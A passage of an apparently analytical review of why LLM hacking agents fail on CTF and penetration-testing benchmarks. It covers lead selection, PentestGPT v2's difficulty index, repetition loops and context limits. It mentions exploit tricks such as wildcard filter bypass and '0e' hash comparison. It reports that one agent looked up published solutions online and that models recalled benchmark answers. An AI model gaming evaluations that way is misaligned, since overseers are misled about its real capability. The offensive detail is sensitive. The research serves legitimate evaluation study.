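- Exploring without exploiting: the agent keeps scanning ports and rereading files but never sends a number.

An agent that drops leads sooner wastes less effort on bad ones but is more likely to abandon good ones.

How long an agent should keep trying a lead depends on how hard the lead is to follow. Suppose a lead has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If a right lead works on 80 per cent of tries, a single failure cuts that chance to 17 per cent, and the agent should probably move on. If a right lead works on only 10 per cent of tries, because the exploit has many details to get right, the chance is still 47 per cent after one failure and 37 per cent after five. The agent can rarely tell which case applies, because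 the number of steps the lead needs is unknown.

Some attacks also show no sign of success until they are nearly complete. *KryptoPilot* (2026) tested an agent on cryptography tasks and found that the agent tended to assume a working attack would give a clear result within one interaction. Statistical attacks don't, because they combine evidence from many interactions.

The scaffold affects whether an agent gives up on a lead too early or sticks with it too long. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents in machine-learning competitions. People changed direction, for instance by replacing the type of model, in 25 per cent of their edits. Two scaffolds running on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, differed widely: Codex changed direction in 9 per cent of edits and MLEvolve in 58 per cent. The best human competitors also went back to an earlier approach in 9 per cent of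 the versions where they could have. Codex did this once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. Hacking may differ, but the comparison suggests that a model's tendency to persist too much or too little is not fixed.

### What the errors look like

Deng and colleagues describe a clear case of premature commitment on Falafel, a practice machine from HackTheBox. PentestGPT extracted a hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password and failed 47 times to recover the password by guessing. The hash began with "0e", and the site treated such hashes as numbers equal to zero when comparing them. PentestGPT never considered that any password whose hash had the same form would therefore work.

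In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) reviewed three stalled runs of an older version of PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5 and found similar behaviour in all of them. In one, the agent found a file whose name was the password it needed. It mistook the file's contents, a decoy, for the password, and then spent about ten rounds guessing login details.

A wrong idea can ruin an attempt well before it is obvious in the transcript. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measured this in software repair by resuming an attempt many times from different steps. In one task, 9 of 32 runs succeeded when resumed from step 5. None of 32 succeeded from step 6, where the agent decided that the bug was in a different part of the program but only ran a harmless file search. Three LLM judges placed the failure at step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong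 diagnosis in full, and a fourth placed it at step 49.

Agents also abandon leads that have already worked. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) reports cases in which the hacking agent VulnBot obtained a shell on the target but concluded that its exploit had failed. The detour that followed roughly doubled the number of rounds it used. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to agents misjudging why a step failed. In one demonstration, the agent downloaded a faulty exploit script but kept the lead and switched to Metasploit, a standard collection of exploits, which got it into the machine.

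*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found a related problem in reasoning models of the o1 generation working without tools. When they answered hard questions wrongly, they had often started on a correct idea and dropped it. *SteadyThought* (2026) tries to correct this by training models to prefer finishing a promising idea over switching away from it.

Lovelace and colleagues also provide the best recent example of exploring without exploiting. They ran Claude Opus 5 three times on a long HackTheBox target called Enigma (unrelated to the EnIGMA scaffold). The scaffold made the model label each task it set itself, using labels such as "enumerate", "test" or "exploit". The model set itself 56 to 59 tasks per run, including 24 to 26 for enumeration and 27 to 32 for testing. Two of the final records contained no exploit tasks, and the third contained four, none of which gained access.

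The agent kept dividing the same two services into smaller questions. It wasn't forgetting its earlier work, because no two tasks had the same objective. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that poor planning held the agent back. But if it never found a flaw it could exploit, the failure was one of understanding. The evidence for poor planning is stronger in the Kimi runs, where the transcripts contained the information the agent needed.

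### The 200 failed transcripts

Deng and colleagues divided the 200 agent failures they studied into capability gaps and complexity barriers. In a capability gap, the agent described the right attack but couldn't carry it out. In a complexity barrier, the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same attempt but lost track of how to proceed.

| Kind of failure | Share of the 200 failures |
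|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Complexity barriers** | **58%** |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Premature commitment | 16% |
| Too much exploration, too little exploitation | 12% |
| Failing to link the stages of an attack | 12% |

Premature commitment and excessive exploration, the two forms of poor lead choice, together account for 28 per cent of the failures. The scheme has no category for abandoning a good lead, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. In the reverse-engineering study by Nishizaka and colleagues, sticking to a failing plan was the most common label.

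The mix of failures changes with task length. Capability gaps made up most failures on XBOW, a set of 104 web tasks that typically take one to three steps. Complexity barriers made up most failures on GOAD, a practice network of five machines where an attack takes five to ten steps. So the overall split of 42 to 58 depends on how many transcripts came from each benchmark.

Deng and colleagues' test gives only modest support to their claim that better tools resolve capability gaps. When they gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, its solve rate on XBOW rose from 27 to 38 per cent. They had classed 68 per cent of XBOW failures as capability gaps, but the documentation removed only about 15 per cent of PentestGPT's failures, possibly because the agent also lacked other things.

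The two categories are also less distinct than the table implies. An agent may use its tools well and still not know the one technique a target requires. On Falafel, the researchers' improved agent stopped guessing passwords partly because its scaffold retrieved a document on the "0e" trick.

### The Task Difficulty Index

Deng and colleagues trace all the complexity barriers to one cause: agents can't tell how difficult a lead is while they are following it. Their remedy is PentestGPT v2, an agent that keeps its leads in a tree and calculates a Task Difficulty Index (TDI) for each branch:

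TDI = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and a higher index means a harder lead:

- H is the horizon, the model's estimate of how many steps remain. The scaffold rescales the estimates so that the shortest active branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
- E is confidence in the evidence, averaged over the steps that led to this point. A working login or shell scores 1.0, a confirmed flaw with an available exploit 0.8, a plausible hypothesis 0.5, and a speculative one 0.3.
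- C is the share of the context window already in use.
- S is the success rate of earlier actions on the branch, smoothed so that a few results don't push it to 0 or 1. With the usual smoothing, which adds one success and one failure, three failures in a row give 1/5, or 0.2.

The scaffold rescales H because GPT-4o's estimates of the number of steps were off by 4.2 on average in a pilot study of 50 transcripts. The estimates still ranked the branches fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

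If the index is above 0.6, the agent explores further. If it is below 0.3, the agent tries to exploit the lead. In between, the model sees the scores and chooses. Here are two invented leads:

| Term | Weak lead | Adds to index | Strong lead | Adds to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (H) | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Evidence (E) | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Context load (C) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
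| Success rate (S) | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| **TDI** | | **0.71** | | **0.28** |
| **Action** | | **Explore** | | **Exploit** |

The index mixes facts about the lead with facts about the agent. If the context window filled from 50 to 70 per cent, the strong lead's index would rise to 0.32 and the agent would no longer exploit it automatically, although nothing about the target had changed. Raising the index may be sensible, because a model with a crowded context makes more mistakes, but the increase doesn't measure whether the lead is right. Rescaling the horizon also hides the size of the gap between two branches. If they need an estimated three and four steps, they get 0 and 1, the same values as if they needed three and thirty.

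The index also affects which branch the agent works on next. The scaffold picks the branch with the highest value of

φ + √2 × √(ln N / Nₙ) − 0.5 × TDI,

where φ is the branch's estimated promise, N is the number of actions so far, and Nₙ is the number spent on this branch. The middle term favours branches that the agent has barely tried. Each failure also lowers φ, so a branch that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.34 after three failures.

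Deng and colleagues varied the weight on difficulty, normally 0.5, on 30 practice machines. With no penalty for difficulty, the agent backtracked in 12 per cent of cases and completed 68.4 per cent of subtasks. At 0.5 it backtracked in 34 per cent and completed 73.8 per cent, and at 1.0 it backtracked in 51 per cent and completed 69.8 per cent. These results are consistent with both too much and too little persistence doing harm, but the differences are small, and the researchers used the same machines to choose the setting.

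### Pruning

PentestGPT v2 stops working on a branch, or prunes it, if the index stays above 0.8 after at least three attempts. It can reopen the branch if it later finds a password or other credential that might help. On the practice machines, a stricter rule dropped more good leads and a looser one wasted more effort:

| Pruning rule | Good branches dropped | Average attempts wasted on hopeless branches | Subtasks completed |
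|---|---|---|---|
| Index above 0.7 after 2 attempts | 8.4% | 2.1 | 71.2% |
| Index above 0.8 after 3 attempts | 2.8% | 4.1 | 73.8% |
| Index above 0.9 after 3 attempts | 1.2% | 6.9 | 72.1% |

The agent wrongly dropped a good lead on PlayerTwo, the only one of 13 machines in another benchmark that it failed to break into. The machine used a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service and sent it malformed messages to look for a flaw, but pruned the branch after three failures. The index can't distinguish a hopeless lead from one that needs a new idea.

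Deng and colleagues attribute this pruning to repeated failures and a long estimated horizon, but those two terms aren't enough in their formula. Even with the longest horizon, the weakest evidence and a success rate of zero, the index is only 0.71 when the context is empty, and it passes 0.8 only if the context window is more than 45 per cent full. Whether the agent drops a lead can therefore depend on how much text it has accumulated elsewhere.

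### Does the index help?

The researchers added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| Version | XBOW tasks solved | Machines fully compromised, of 13 | GOAD machines compromised, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools and reference documents | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty index and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

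Better tools helped most on the short tasks and not at all on GOAD, which fits the researchers' account of the two kinds of failure. But the third version added both the index and the tree search, so the table doesn't show what the index contributed. The GOAD result is also based on one extra machine in a single network.

On the 13 machines, the new agent explored 7.8 branches on average, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and changed direction after 5.1 steps rather than 12.4.

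The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that difficulty assessment cut the rate of complexity failures from 58 to 27 per cent while the rate of capability failures stayed the same. It doesn't say what the 27 per cent is a share of. It can't be a share of the remaining failures, because capability failures would then have risen from 42 to 73 per cent. The figures can't be shares of all attempts either, because 58 and 42 add up to 100, which would mean that no attempts succeeded before difficulty assessment was added.

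The two figures are consistent only if both are shares of the original 200 failures. Complexity failures would then have fallen from 116 to 54 while the 84 capability failures remained, so complexity barriers would still account for 39 per cent of the remaining failures. The ablation is better evidence than this claim, because the paper describes no experiment that reran those 200 attempts. Such a rerun would also need a comparison without the index, since some failed attempts succeed on a second try anyway.

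### A second look at web tasks

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested whether a plan keeps an agent on a good lead. They chose 30 XBOW tasks covering 14 kinds of flaw and solved each one by hand, because XBOW's makers don't release solutions. They then built three agents:

- The executor explored the target, chose an attack and carried it out alone.
- The second agent added an evaluator, a model that scored the executor's reason for each action and could block the action up to three times.
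- The third also added a planner, which studied the target first and gave the other two models a plan.

Each agent had three runs per task, with up to 50 steps per run. The researchers also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 once per task. All the models date from 2025.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
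| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 of 30 | – | – | 36.7 |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 |
| With evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 |
| With evaluator and planner | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 | – | 19 of 30 | 45.5 |

The planner and evaluator made success more consistent but didn't raise the best result. Together they also cut the average cost per task from $0.90 to $0.59, although each run took almost three times as long. The gain in consistency was only eight more successful runs out of 90, so part of it could be luck. Claude Code did slightly better than it appears to in the table, because it solved 19 tasks in one run each, while the GPT-5 agents needed three runs per task.

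In failed runs, the executor tended to lose focus and try one plausible idea after another, which Bouchari and colleagues call "scholar-like enumeration". This also happened in some successful runs. In one, the agent discovered at step 9 that it could read other customers' receipts by changing the order number. It then tried six unrelated things, such as looking for an administration page and a page called "flag". At step 22 it tried many order numbers and found the flag in one receipt.

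In one failed run, the agent had to make a web page run an attacker's script, an attack known as cross-site scripting. By step 31 it had found that a space before a tag's name got the tag past the site's filter, but it never used this discovery. By step 36 it had started searching the site's images for the text of a flag, and it was still searching when it reached the 50-step limit.

In the failed run, the agent may have been unable to finish pursuing the good lead it appeared to abandon. Bouchari and colleagues explain that cross-site scripting needs a browser to run the script, and their agents had none, which a better plan wouldn't have fixed.

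Agents with a planner more often ended failed runs early, after about 40 steps on average, when they judged that their plan wouldn't work. However, *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that coding agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan.

### The 11 unsolved tasks

The planner identified the right kind of flaw in 23 of the 30 tasks, and the agent solved 19 of those. No agent recognised the flaw in the other seven. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the flaw is the main bottleneck, and they describe four groups of unsolved tasks:

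- Cross-site scripting: the planner recognised the flaw every time, but the agent had no browser.
- Blind database injection and command injection: the agent had to refine its input over many steps, and the researchers think the growing history degraded its reasoning.
- Business logic: the flaw was in the site's rules, such as the order of steps in a purchase, while the agents looked for standard technical faults.
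- Race conditions: the attack required several requests at almost the same moment. The researchers' agents acted strictly one step at a time. Claude Code could have run tasks in parallel but didn't realise that it needed to.

The explanation for the injection tasks doesn't fit the counts well. Only four tasks failed after the planner had identified the flaw, and three of them were the cross-site scripting tasks. So at most one injection task can have failed only because its exploit was long and confusing, and in the others the planner must have missed the flaw.

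These results also show that better persistence can't fix every failure. An agent can't commit to a lead it hasn't thought of, and one without a browser gains nothing by sticking with cross-site scripting. Better choice of leads would probably have helped most on the seven tasks that the executor solved in only one or two of its three runs.

### Why the solve rates differ

PentestGPT v2 solved up to 91 per cent of XBOW tasks, while the best agents in the study by Bouchari and colleagues solved 63 per cent. Both are best-of-three figures, except that Claude Code had one run, so the scoring method explains little of the gap. PentestGPT v2 still averaged 89 per cent.

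| Agent | Model | XBOW tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent, as run by Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 104 | 61% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 104 | 85% |
| PentestGPT v2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 104 | 91% |
| Bouchari and colleagues' agents | GPT-5 | 30 | 63% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 63% |

The two studies roughly agree about ordinary agents, but PentestGPT v2 is the exception. Model differences can't explain that exception, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 63 per cent in one scaffold and 91 per cent in the other.

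Part of the gap probably comes from differences in tasks and tools. Bouchari and colleagues picked tasks to cover many kinds of flaw, so rare and awkward kinds may make up a larger share of their 30 tasks than of the full 104. PentestGPT v2 also had 38 security tools and a library of attack techniques. The XBOW benchmark includes cross-site scripting tasks, but none of PentestGPT v2's nine failures involved them, so the agent must have had some way to complete them.

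Access to published solutions may explain some of the rest. Li and colleagues say that PentestGPT v2 searched the internet and found other people's solutions and exploit scripts. Deng and colleagues had excluded such solutions from the agent's library, but it could still find them online. Li and colleagues prohibited this when they ran the agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten HackTheBox machines released in 2026. PentestGPT v2 completed 36.2 per cent of the subtasks and plain Claude Code completed 34.2 per cent. Li and colleagues' own system, MazeRunner, which uses a separate model to diagnose failures before the agent drops a lead, completed 47.7 per cent.

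Li and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and ten machines is a small sample. PentestGPT v2 also did well in a live HackTheBox season in 2025, breaking into 10 of 13 new machines whose official solutions were still secret. Even so, its two-point advantage over Claude Code is a reason to doubt that the difficulty index accounts for much of the 91 per cent.

Li and colleagues also observed models recognising XBOW tasks and recalling their solutions from training. In their preliminary test, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 broke into all the XBOW targets. This result is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's score of 19 out of 30 with a stronger model, unless the two groups used tasks of very different difficulty. Running PentestGPT v2 on Bouchari and colleagues' 30 tasks with web access blocked would settle most of the question, but nobody has done this yet.

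### Choosing among many targets

Most benchmarks give the agent one target that is known to be solvable. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put 40 vulnerable web services on one machine, so the system also had to decide when to give up on a target. The system worked through each service with a chain of short-lived agents. Each agent passed its findings and failed attempts to the next, and the scaffold could mark a service as a dead end. Gemini 3 Pro captured 11 correct flags, the most of six models from 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro captured 8, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 captured 7 each.

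The researchers then varied the budget for each agent and the maximum number of agents per service:

| Budget per agent | Maximum agents | GPT-5.2: services solved | GPT-5.2: agents per solved service / dead end | Opus 4.5: services solved | Opus 4.5: agents per solved service / dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 10 | 25 | 1.2 / 8.1 | 10 | 1.7 / 9.3 |
| $0.30 | 7 | 22 | 1.2 / 4.3 | 10 | 1.9 / 5.1 |
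| $1.00 | 4 | 24 | 1.2 / 3.9 | 15 | 1.6 / 3.8 |

"Solved" must have a looser meaning here than in the main test, where GPT-5.2 captured only seven correct flags. Rani and colleagues conclude that extra agents rarely turn a failing attempt into a success. The low number of agents per solved service supports this. The high number per dead end adds little evidence, because a chain stops when it finds a flag and otherwise continues towards the limit, so failures will use more agents however well the agents choose their leads.

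In one of their case studies, a rule that dropped any lead after three failed agents would have ended a successful chain of attempts halfway. A web page passed a date format to the system's command line, and a filter blocked common commands. The first GPT-5.2 agent suspected a flaw and the second confirmed it, but the next three failed to get past the filter. A critic, a separate model that steps in after three agents have failed, suggested disguising the command's name with wildcard characters. The sixth agent tried this and got the flag. The chain took 36 rounds and cost about $4.

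## Repeating the same commands

In the failed Countersign attempt described earlier, the agent reran an unsuccessful script 25 times. Agents repeat commands like this partly because each command and its output become part of the model's next input. If the command achieved nothing, the next input is almost the same as the last one, so the model tends to make the same choice. The main difference is an extra copy of the failed command, which research on text generation suggests makes another repetition more likely.

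### How repetition feeds on itself

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) put copies of the sentence "Answer is A" into a model's input and measured the probability that the model would then write "A" after "Answer is". With enough copies, the probability rose from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect is stronger for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability. An agent's own commands usually have a high probability, since the model generated them. The effect also occurs in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple" into conversations with two such models. The more often it inserted the word, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

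Agents may also copy the structure of whole responses. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it writes each token. When a model wrote the tenth token of a response, for example, it gave unusual weight to text around the tenth token of its earlier responses, as if using them as templates. Agents may copy bad responses as readily as good ones, since *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models stuck equally closely to their previous answers whether the conversation so far was of high or low quality.

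If an agent repeats its last command with probability q at each step, a run of identical commands lasts 1/(1 − q) steps on average, counting the first. That is 2 steps if q is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If each repetition also raises q, the agent becomes less likely to leave the loop the longer it lasts.

The scaffold's decoding settings also affect repetition. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most likely token. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that repetition strongly reinforces itself under greedy decoding and that some randomness weakens the effect. Loop rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different decoding settings.

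### Exact copies, small variations and fresh starts

On Countersign, repetition could take three forms:

- Exact repetition: the agent sends 1000 again and again.
- Trivial variation: it renames its script or changes the time limit, but still reads the bytes in the wrong order.
- Starting over: it lists the files, rereads `service.py` and goes through the whole attempt again, including the mistake.

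A rule that looks for identical commands in a row misses other kinds of repetition. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) define "step repetition" more broadly, as redoing a phase of work with the same goal, tool and target although nothing relevant has changed. They used GPT-5 to apply this definition to failed attempts at general command-line tasks by three models from 2026. Step repetition was among the most frequent failures for all three, and was more common in the two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, than in the much larger GLM-5.2. They also describe a rarer form, in which the agent overflows its context and then proposes an approach that has already failed as if it were new.

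Broader definitions of repetition need more judgment, because a small change to a command can matter. In one Cybench transcript, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to reach a server with `nc -zv robust:1337 80` and, eight commands later, with `nc -v robust 1337`. The second command corrected the format of the address, although it looks like a trivial variation of the first. It also failed, but this time because the connection timed out.

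### Tunnel vision

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) counted loops with a fixed rule. They mainly studied how far an attacker with little computing power could improve a hacking agent. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a 2024 model, in NYU's baseline scaffold and removed the tool for giving up, which may have produced extra loops because a stuck agent had to keep going.

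The rule labels a failure "tunnel vision" if the agent issued the same command over its last five turns before the round limit. The other categories are:

- Format mismatch: the scaffold couldn't parse the agent's replies.
- Wrong flag: the agent submitted wrong flags until it reached the limit.
- Context window exceeded: the history passed 128,000 tokens.
- Maximum rounds exceeded: the agent reached the limit for some other reason.
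- Other: anything else.

These are each category's shares of the failures, calculated from the study's average counts:

| Category | Cybench, 20 rounds | InterCode-CTF, 20 rounds | NYU CTF Bench, 10 rounds | NYU CTF Bench, 20 rounds | NYU CTF Bench, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rounds exceeded | 48% | 45% | 67% | 55% | 38% |
| Format mismatch | 30% | 18% | 7% | 21% | 31% |
| Tunnel vision | 13% | 6% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
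| Context window exceeded | 6% | 23% | 7% | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong flag | 2% | 8% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Failed tasks, on average | 37.4 of 40 | 16.2 of 36 | 194.9 of 200 | 193.5 of 200 | 193.2 of 200 |

Tripling the number of rounds on NYU CTF Bench led to fewer than two extra solved tasks. It mostly changed how attempts failed. Fewer ran out of rounds, and more ended in unreadable replies or a full context window. Tunnel vision also became less common, but this doesn't show that agents escaped their loops. That category includes only loops still running at the round limit, so a loop that fills the context window first is counted elsewhere.

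In one InterCode-CTF attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent began repeating itself at round 5 and kept proposing to inspect the same list of memory addresses by hand until the attempt ended. If q had stayed at 0.9, a run that long would have had a 0.3 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent at 0.99. Wei and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of q's typical value, but it shows why extra rounds may not help.

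### Cause or symptom?

A loop can ruin an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. On Countersign, an agent that reread the code after the second "wrong" would have had plenty of budget left to correct the byte order. But an agent may also loop because it has no better idea. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites work by Ivgi and colleagues in which models repeated themselves when they were unsure what to write next, and smaller models did so more often. *Reveree*'s finding that failed attempts repeat more commands fits both explanations.

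The evidence on remedies suggests that loops cause some failures but are more often only symptoms. Breaking a loop sometimes seems to raise the solve rate, but more often the agent fails in another way instead.

### Writing down the reasoning

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when it records its reasoning. In their standard scaffold, each response contained a reflection on the last output, a plan, a thought about the next step, a log of the commands run so far, and the next command. In the "action-only" version, each response contained only the command. Since the scaffold kept only the last three responses and outputs, the plan and the log were the agent's main record of anything older.

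Each model had three attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 40 tasks with the standard scaffold and 6 with the action-only one, while GPT-4o solved 7 and 5. Differences this small could be due to chance. When the researchers broke the tasks into guided steps, GPT-4o did slightly better without the written reasoning, completing 44 per cent of the steps, compared with 40 per cent with it.

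The transcripts show more clearly how reasoning can help. In a task called "It Has Begun", a script contains the first half of the flag written backwards and the second half in an encoded form. With the standard scaffold, GPT-4o decoded the second half, noted that it was only a fragment, kept looking and solved the task. All three action-only attempts submitted too soon, with only the second half in the flag format. Two had decoded it, and the third had left it encoded.

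Those attempts failed because the agent stopped early, but in an action-only attempt at another task, "Unbreakable", the agent looped. It wrote an exploit script, ran it, listed the files, read the task's code and its own script, then ran the script again and reread the task's code. It never issued the same command twice in a row, so a rule like Wei and colleagues' would miss this loop.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition to lost context. This explanation fits the second run of the script, because the first had already dropped out of the three-step memory. It fits the second reading of the code less well, because the first reading was only three steps old and should still have been in memory unless the 6,000-token input limit had cut it off.

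Both models date from 2024. Newer ones usually reason before they act and can take in far more history. Written reasoning still helps some of them, as the ReAct prompt did in *Reveree*. The action-only problem partly returns when a scaffold discards the model's hidden reasoning after each turn, as the UK AI Security Institute's did.

### Starting again with a clean history

Starting a new attempt removes the repeated commands from the model's input. Wei and colleagues tried this on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, with up to ten attempts per task. In one version, the model also read its last failed transcript and wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold added this advice to the next prompt. They also tested training the model on its own successes and having the model rewrite part of the scaffold.

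| Set-up | Failed tasks, on average | Tunnel vision, on average | Tunnel vision as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16.2 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Ten attempts, plain restarts | 7.0 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Ten attempts, with written advice | 6.7 | 0.6 | 9% |
| One attempt, after 5 passes of training | 16.8 | 0.9 | 5% |
| One attempt, after 10 passes of training | 16.6 | 1.8 | 11% |
| One attempt, scaffold rewritten nine times | 13.4 | 0.2 | 1% |

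Plain restarts more than halved the number of failed tasks and cut format mismatches from 2.4 to 0.1, but they barely reduced tunnel vision. So the format mismatches mostly occurred on tasks that the agent could solve on another try, while almost all the loops occurred on tasks that it failed on all ten attempts. This is good evidence that these loops were symptoms, although there was only about one loop per pass through the 36 tasks.

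Wei and colleagues take the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 with written advice as a sign that the agent became less fixated. But the number fluctuated between 0.4 and 1.0 over the ten attempts, and tunnel vision made up a larger share of the failures at the end than at the start. The agent also solved only slightly more tasks with the advice than with plain restarts.

Restarts also helped the newer models in Suvarna and colleagues' study. On one set of 100 command-line tasks, Tmax-9B succeeded in 55 per cent of single attempts and solved 84 per cent of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 73 and 92 per cent. The small models were worse at recognising which of their attempts had succeeded, but a CTF evaluator does that for them. Restarting requires a target that the scaffold can reset. A real login page might lock the account after a few failures, and the account would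 still be locked on the next attempt.

A scaffold can also clear the history partway through an attempt. Wan and colleagues let it grow to 12 turns, deleted all but the latest one, and then let it grow again. They tested this on eight games and simulated tasks, with an average score out of 100:

| Model | Full history | History cleared periodically |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 59.2 |
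| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 71.1 |

Deleting text gives the model no new information, so something in the full history must have been hurting its performance. This is the best evidence that repetition can cause failure, though long histories may also hurt in other ways, such as by distracting the model. All three models are small and date from 2024 and 2025.

CTF agents might gain less, because they often need a password or address they found many turns earlier. GPT-4o mini did worse with its history cleared on two of the eight tasks, a simulated household and an online shop. On a web-research benchmark that required collecting facts over many turns, the model scored 29 when it kept the last six turns and 25 when it kept none.

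### Training on successful attempts

Zhuo and colleagues measured how often their models got stuck, which they defined as taking the same action three times in a row. Training on simulated CTF transcripts cut Qwen3-8B's average rate from 46 to 19 per cent. They used greedy decoding, which encourages loops, so both rates are probably higher than they would be with some randomness in sampling.

The same model's average solve rate rose from 13 to 23 per cent. Even if every extra success came from an attempt that would otherwise have looped, these successes would account for only about a third of the reduction in loops. Most of the attempts that no longer looped must therefore have failed in some other way.

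Training had the opposite effect in Wei and colleagues' study. Five passes through the data left tunnel vision unchanged, and ten doubled it. They attribute the increase to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They had only 33 successful transcripts, all generated by the model they were training. Zhuo and colleagues had 9,464 transcripts from a different model and trained on them for two passes. They had also told the model playing the hacker to make mistakes and correct them, so the transcripts contained many examples of recovering from mistakes. These differences probably explain the opposite results, but the two studies also started from different models.

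*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* falls between the two in scale. Training on 486 successful attempts at real tasks raised solve rates by up to 9.9 percentage points. The researchers kept at most two attempts per task so easy tasks wouldn't dominate the training. A higher solve rate doesn't by itself show that the agents looped less, since they may have learned new techniques instead.

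Wan and colleagues trained models directly to avoid repetition. They had each model choose an action twice from the same situation, once with a long history and once with a short one, and trained it to prefer the choice it made with the short one. With the full history, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9.

### Detecting loops

A scaffold could apply the same rules while the agent is running and step in when it detects a loop. If a loop starts at round 5 of 20, a rule that triggers after three identical commands would stop it at round 7, leaving the agent 13 rounds to try something else. A rule that triggers after five would stop it at round 9, leaving 11 rounds.

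A scaffold can detect that an agent is stuck without being able to suggest what it should do instead. When Zhuo and colleagues generated their training transcripts, one model played the hacker and a second played the computer, giving a short hint whenever the hacker kept making mistakes. Without hints, the hacker rarely captured a flag. But the second model had the published solution, which no scaffold would have in a real test.

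A stock warning may not be enough either. In Wei and colleagues' 60-round example, the scaffold's last message was "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgment." A sentence sent after every repetition becomes another repeated line in the history. Deleting the duplicate turns along with the warning might work better.

The detector also has to ignore useful repetition. An agent may need to run one command several times to check on a password cracker or collect numbers from Countersign. Comparing outputs as well as commands would help, because each new connection to Countersign brings a different number, whereas the faulty script prints "wrong" every time.

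## Running out of context and budget

An agent that repeats a failed command also uses up its limits, because every repetition lengthens the history and costs money. People often describe three different problems as "running out":

- Overflow: the history no longer fits the context window.
- Overlooking: the history fits, but the model fails to use something in it.
- Spent budget: the attempt reaches its cap on tokens, money, steps or time.

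On Countersign, the scaffold might drop `service.py` when the history gets too long for the context window. Or the agent might still have the file in its window but overlook the stated byte order when it decodes the number. Or the money might run out before the agent tests its script. A larger window would help only with the first problem, and a larger budget mainly with the last.

### How soon each limit arrives

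Suppose each step adds 4,000 tokens to the history, and the model processes the whole history again at every step. A 200,000-token window is full after 50 steps, by which point the model has processed 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or 5.1 million. A cap of 2.5 million total tokens would have stopped the agent after 34 steps, with the window about two-thirds full. The agent could use a budget of 50 million only if the scaffold kept shortening the history, because otherwise the window would fill long before the agent reached the cap.

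The number of tool calls a dollar cap allows also depends on the model's price. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models on 39 Cybench tasks. Their totals work out at about 3.4 cents per tool call for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3 cents for DeepSeek v4 Flash, so the same cap buys roughly twelve times as many calls with the cheaper model.

Some scaffolds also limit the size of a single model call. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) used a reference value of 45,000 tokens for the input and output of one call. It notes that a truncated call can spoil one action but doesn't mean the whole run has exhausted its budget.

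### Exit reasons in CTFusion

Lee and colleagues gave each attempt at NYU CTF Bench about $3. These are the exit reasons for the 2,866 attempts that failed:

| Exit reason | All failures | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
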